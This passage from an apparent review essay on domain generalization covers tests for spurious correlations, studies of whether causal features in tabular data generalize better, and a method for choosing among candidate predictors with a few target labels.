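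Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features. They show that when these conditions hold, accuracy in the training domains is not strongly positively correlated with accuracy in the test domain. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), an earlier workshop paper on the same idea, one sufficient change is that the spurious correlation reverses in the test domain or becomes weak enough relative to the noise. Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues examined still show a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies, known as accuracy on the line. They suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build better datasets.

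The absence of this pattern doesn't prove that a benchmark is suitable. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy data and nuisance features can be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated. We therefore need to know why the accuracies don't rise together before we can attribute this to a spurious correlation.

An average can also hide the models' failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches a test set for examples on which models with higher accuracy in training do worse. In widely used benchmarks, it found subsets of such examples, some with more than half of the test data. A search like this could find some examples by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for these subsets because their content was coherent. For chest X-rays, for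 example, MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that models that were better at diagnosis overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) controlled the spurious correlation in its experiments and found that specialised methods beat ERM significantly only when that correlation was extreme and then reversed in the test domain. In those cases ERM did worse than chance, and the specialised methods still did far worse than a model trained without the spurious correlation. The large gains described earlier for RepLIn on Windmill and for transplants on reversed Colored MNIST also came from tests that deliberately broke a correlation.

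*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that methods that do well on one benchmark with spurious correlations often do poorly on others, and that only a few methods are robust across tasks.

The test by Salaudeen and colleagues weakens DomainBed as evidence that avoiding spurious correlations is pointless. It identifies datasets with shifts where avoiding them should help, but it doesn't measure how common those shifts are in practice. If most new domains resemble those where accuracy rises with accuracy on the training domains, ERM is usually a sensible choice.

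### Causal features in tabular data

Image benchmarks test training methods, but it's rarely clear which features of an image are causal. Tables about people have named columns, so experts can judge which ones affect the label. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 such prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, and sorted the features into overlapping groups:

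- Causal: the feature almost certainly affects the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.
- Arguably causal: all causal features, plus those where the effect may run both ways or is plausible but uncertain.
- Anti-causal: the label almost certainly affects the feature, and the opposite is hard to argue.

In one task, the label is whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains are racial groups. The four causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, because diabetes increases the risk of both.

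For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including tree ensembles and neural networks. They chose the settings using only data from the training domains, then measured accuracy in the training domains and in a new one. The main results took about 42,000 models:

- In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the best accuracy in both the training and the new domains, up to error bars.
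- The arguably causal features did at least as well as the smaller causal group in all 16 tasks, again up to error bars.
- In 7 tasks, models with only the causal features often did little more than predict the more common label.
- In 7 tasks, accuracy fell significantly less in the new domain with all features than with causal features. The causal features had the smaller drop only in predicting hospital deaths, where they achieved it by always predicting the more common outcome.
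- In all 5 tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain.

In the eight tasks that had enough training domains, IRM and four other causal training methods did no better than standard models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned a cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

These results are consistent with the theorem behind causal prediction. If the data include every direct cause and the label mechanism is fixed, predicting from the causes gives the lowest worst-case error over arbitrarily large interventions on the features. The shift to a new domain may be much milder than the worst case, and then other features can help. Nastl and Hardt make the same point and question how often the theorem's assumptions hold in data of this kind.

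They also suggest why using all the features works. They write that if each domain is a positive reweighting of the others, the classifier with the lowest possible error in one domain has the lowest possible error in all of them. This is true when the weights depend only on the features, but not in general when the weights depend on the label. In the earlier example of hospitals with different tumour rates, the best prediction for the same feature value was "tumour" in one hospital and "healthy" in the other.

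### Objections to the tabular results

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined the three tasks where causal features trailed by the most. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt labelled causal or arguably causal showed the largest concept shift, meaning that their relation to the label changed most between domains. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. For many of the non-causal features, the relation to the label hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt misclassified the features as causal or that hidden variables confounded them.

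A single feature can also show concept shift when neither of these is true. If Y depends on two causes and the distribution of one changes, the relation between Y and the other cause alone can change.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation with

y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise

where x is the causal feature, r contains the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. They trained one linear model on x alone and another on all features. When s stayed at 1 in the test data, the model with all features did better, but when s became −1, the model with x alone did better. To see the size of the effect, suppose r is a single feature with b = 1, independent of x, and that r and the noise have variance 1. The squared errors are then 1 with all features and 2 with x alone if s stays at 1, but 5 and 2 if it reverses.

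This simulation compares a stable feature with an unstable one, which is not quite the same as comparing a causal feature with a non-causal one. If we read the equation as a mechanism, r also causes y, but its effect on y changes.

Nastl and Hardt tested whether mislabelled features could explain their results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. Almost no subset significantly beat the full set. The exception was a task about whether students answer a question correctly, where accuracy in the new domain improved when the model wasn't given the skill the question tested, one of the clearest causes in the study. These checks reduce the concern about mislabelled features but don't remove it. In the diabetes task, 25 features have over 33 million subsets, so 500 could easily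 miss a good one.

The objections do more to explain the result than to refute it. If hidden confounders and missing causes are common, choosing columns because experts consider them causal won't reliably produce a stable predictor. The tabular study is good evidence about how well this approach works in practice, but weak evidence about what would happen with a complete set of causes and a large shift.

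### How large must the shift be?

Kostin and colleagues give an example in which we can calculate the answer. The label Y, a measure of skin cancer, has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + U_Y, X₃ = Y + U₃ + shift, X₄ = Y + U₄

The causes and the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. From the source domain to the target, the average of each cause rises by t, and so does the shift term in X₃. The mechanism for X₄ stays the same. The table shows the mean squared error in the target for linear models trained on unlimited source data:

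| Features used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and X₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

Using all four features is best until t reaches about 1.2. Beyond that, it's better to leave out the symptom whose mechanism changed and keep the causes and the stable symptom. The causes-only model beats the four-feature model only when t exceeds about 2.4, and it is never as good as the model that also uses the stable symptom. Comparing just the causes-only and four-feature models would miss that better option.

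The example also separates whether a feature is matched, whether it is causal, and whether using it lowers the target error. The errors below are for t = 1. Those in the first two rows follow from the paper's equations but do not appear in its text:

| Features used | Same distribution in source and target? | Causes of Y? | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₄ − X₁ − X₂ | Yes | No | 6.50 |
| X₁ alone | No | Yes | 3.00 |
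| Both causes | No | Yes | 1.00 |
| Both causes and X₄ | No | Two of three | 0.50 |
| All four | No | Two of four | 0.44 |

The combination X₄ − X₁ − X₂ equals U_Y + U₄, so the shift doesn't affect it. But the average of Y rises by 2t in the target. If an encoder's features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, any head on them gives the same average prediction in both. If this average was right in the source, it is too low by 2t in the target, so the squared error there is at least 4t².

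X₁ is a cause, but predicting from it alone gives an error of 2 + t² because the model doesn't account for the change in X₂ in the target domain. Invariant causal prediction can select only X₁ if two source domains differ only in the average of X₁, because every subset that contains X₁ then passes the invariance test and X₁ is the only feature they all share. Kostin and colleagues note that IRM gives the same predictor here as ordinary training on all features.

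### Choosing among candidates with a few target labels

A small labelled sample from the target can help to choose among these models. Kostin and colleagues study this problem for linear regression with d features, a large source sample and n labelled target examples. The user supplies a list of feature subsets that might be invariant, and the algorithm trains one candidate model for each on the source data. It then works in two steps:

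1. Train another model on half of the target examples, and discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from this model's. If none remain, use the target-trained model.
2. Combine the remaining candidates into one predictor using the other half. Discard candidates that are too far from the combination, and repeat until no more can go.

The first step protects against negative transfer, where using source data gives a worse result than ignoring them. Let the excess error be the amount by which a model's target error exceeds that of the best linear model. With unlimited source data and enough target examples, the upper bound has the form

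excess error ≤ min { C·d/n, ε* + M }

C is a constant, and the first term is the usual error rate of a model trained only on the target. In the second term, ε* is the excess error of the best candidate, and M is the extra error from worse candidates that the algorithm can't yet rule out. Δ is the gap in target error between the best candidate and the next best, and m is the number of candidates that remain after the first step. If ε* is small enough, M falls to zero once n is larger than a constant times log(m)/Δ.

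A model trained only on the target needs about d/ε examples to reach an excess error of ε. If the list contains an almost perfect candidate that is clearly better than the rest, the number of target examples needed is roughly proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, however small ε is. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on a target sample of size n has a weaker guarantee, with an extra error of order √(log(number of candidates)/n).

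The excess error also has a lower bound. With two candidates and fewer than about 1/Δ target examples, every algorithm has, for some pair of domains, a fixed positive probability of an excess error of at least Δ/8, even with unlimited source data. Knowing that one candidate is invariant may therefore give no benefit when the two are hard to tell apart, but confusing them also adds an error only of order Δ.

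In the skin cancer example, suppose the candidates are the model with all features and the one that leaves out X₃. The gap between their errors is |t²/9 − 1/6|, or about 0.08 at t = 1.5 and 0.83 at t = 3. The bound's requirement for distinguishing them is 1/Δ, so it is ten times as large for the smaller shift. In simulations with only four target examples and medium shifts, the algorithm did worse than the invariant model, especially when the list of candidates was long. The problem was considerably smaller with eight examples.

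Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list of candidates, which leaves fewer models to distinguish. The theorem does not require any candidate to be causal or invariant. It assumes bounded data, linear models, and source data that are informative about the combinations of features that occur in the target.

Kostin and colleagues tested the algorithm on an optical system with sensors and on the activity of ten genes in single cells. For the optical system, they trained on three domains and used an intervention absent from training as the target. For the genes, they predicted the activity of one from the other nine, and first looked for subsets of the nine that had the same relation to it in every source domain. None of the 512 subsets passed, which they attribute to many unobserved variables. They therefore gave the algorithm all 512 models, and it selected among them using the target examples,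 without first narrowing them by invariance.
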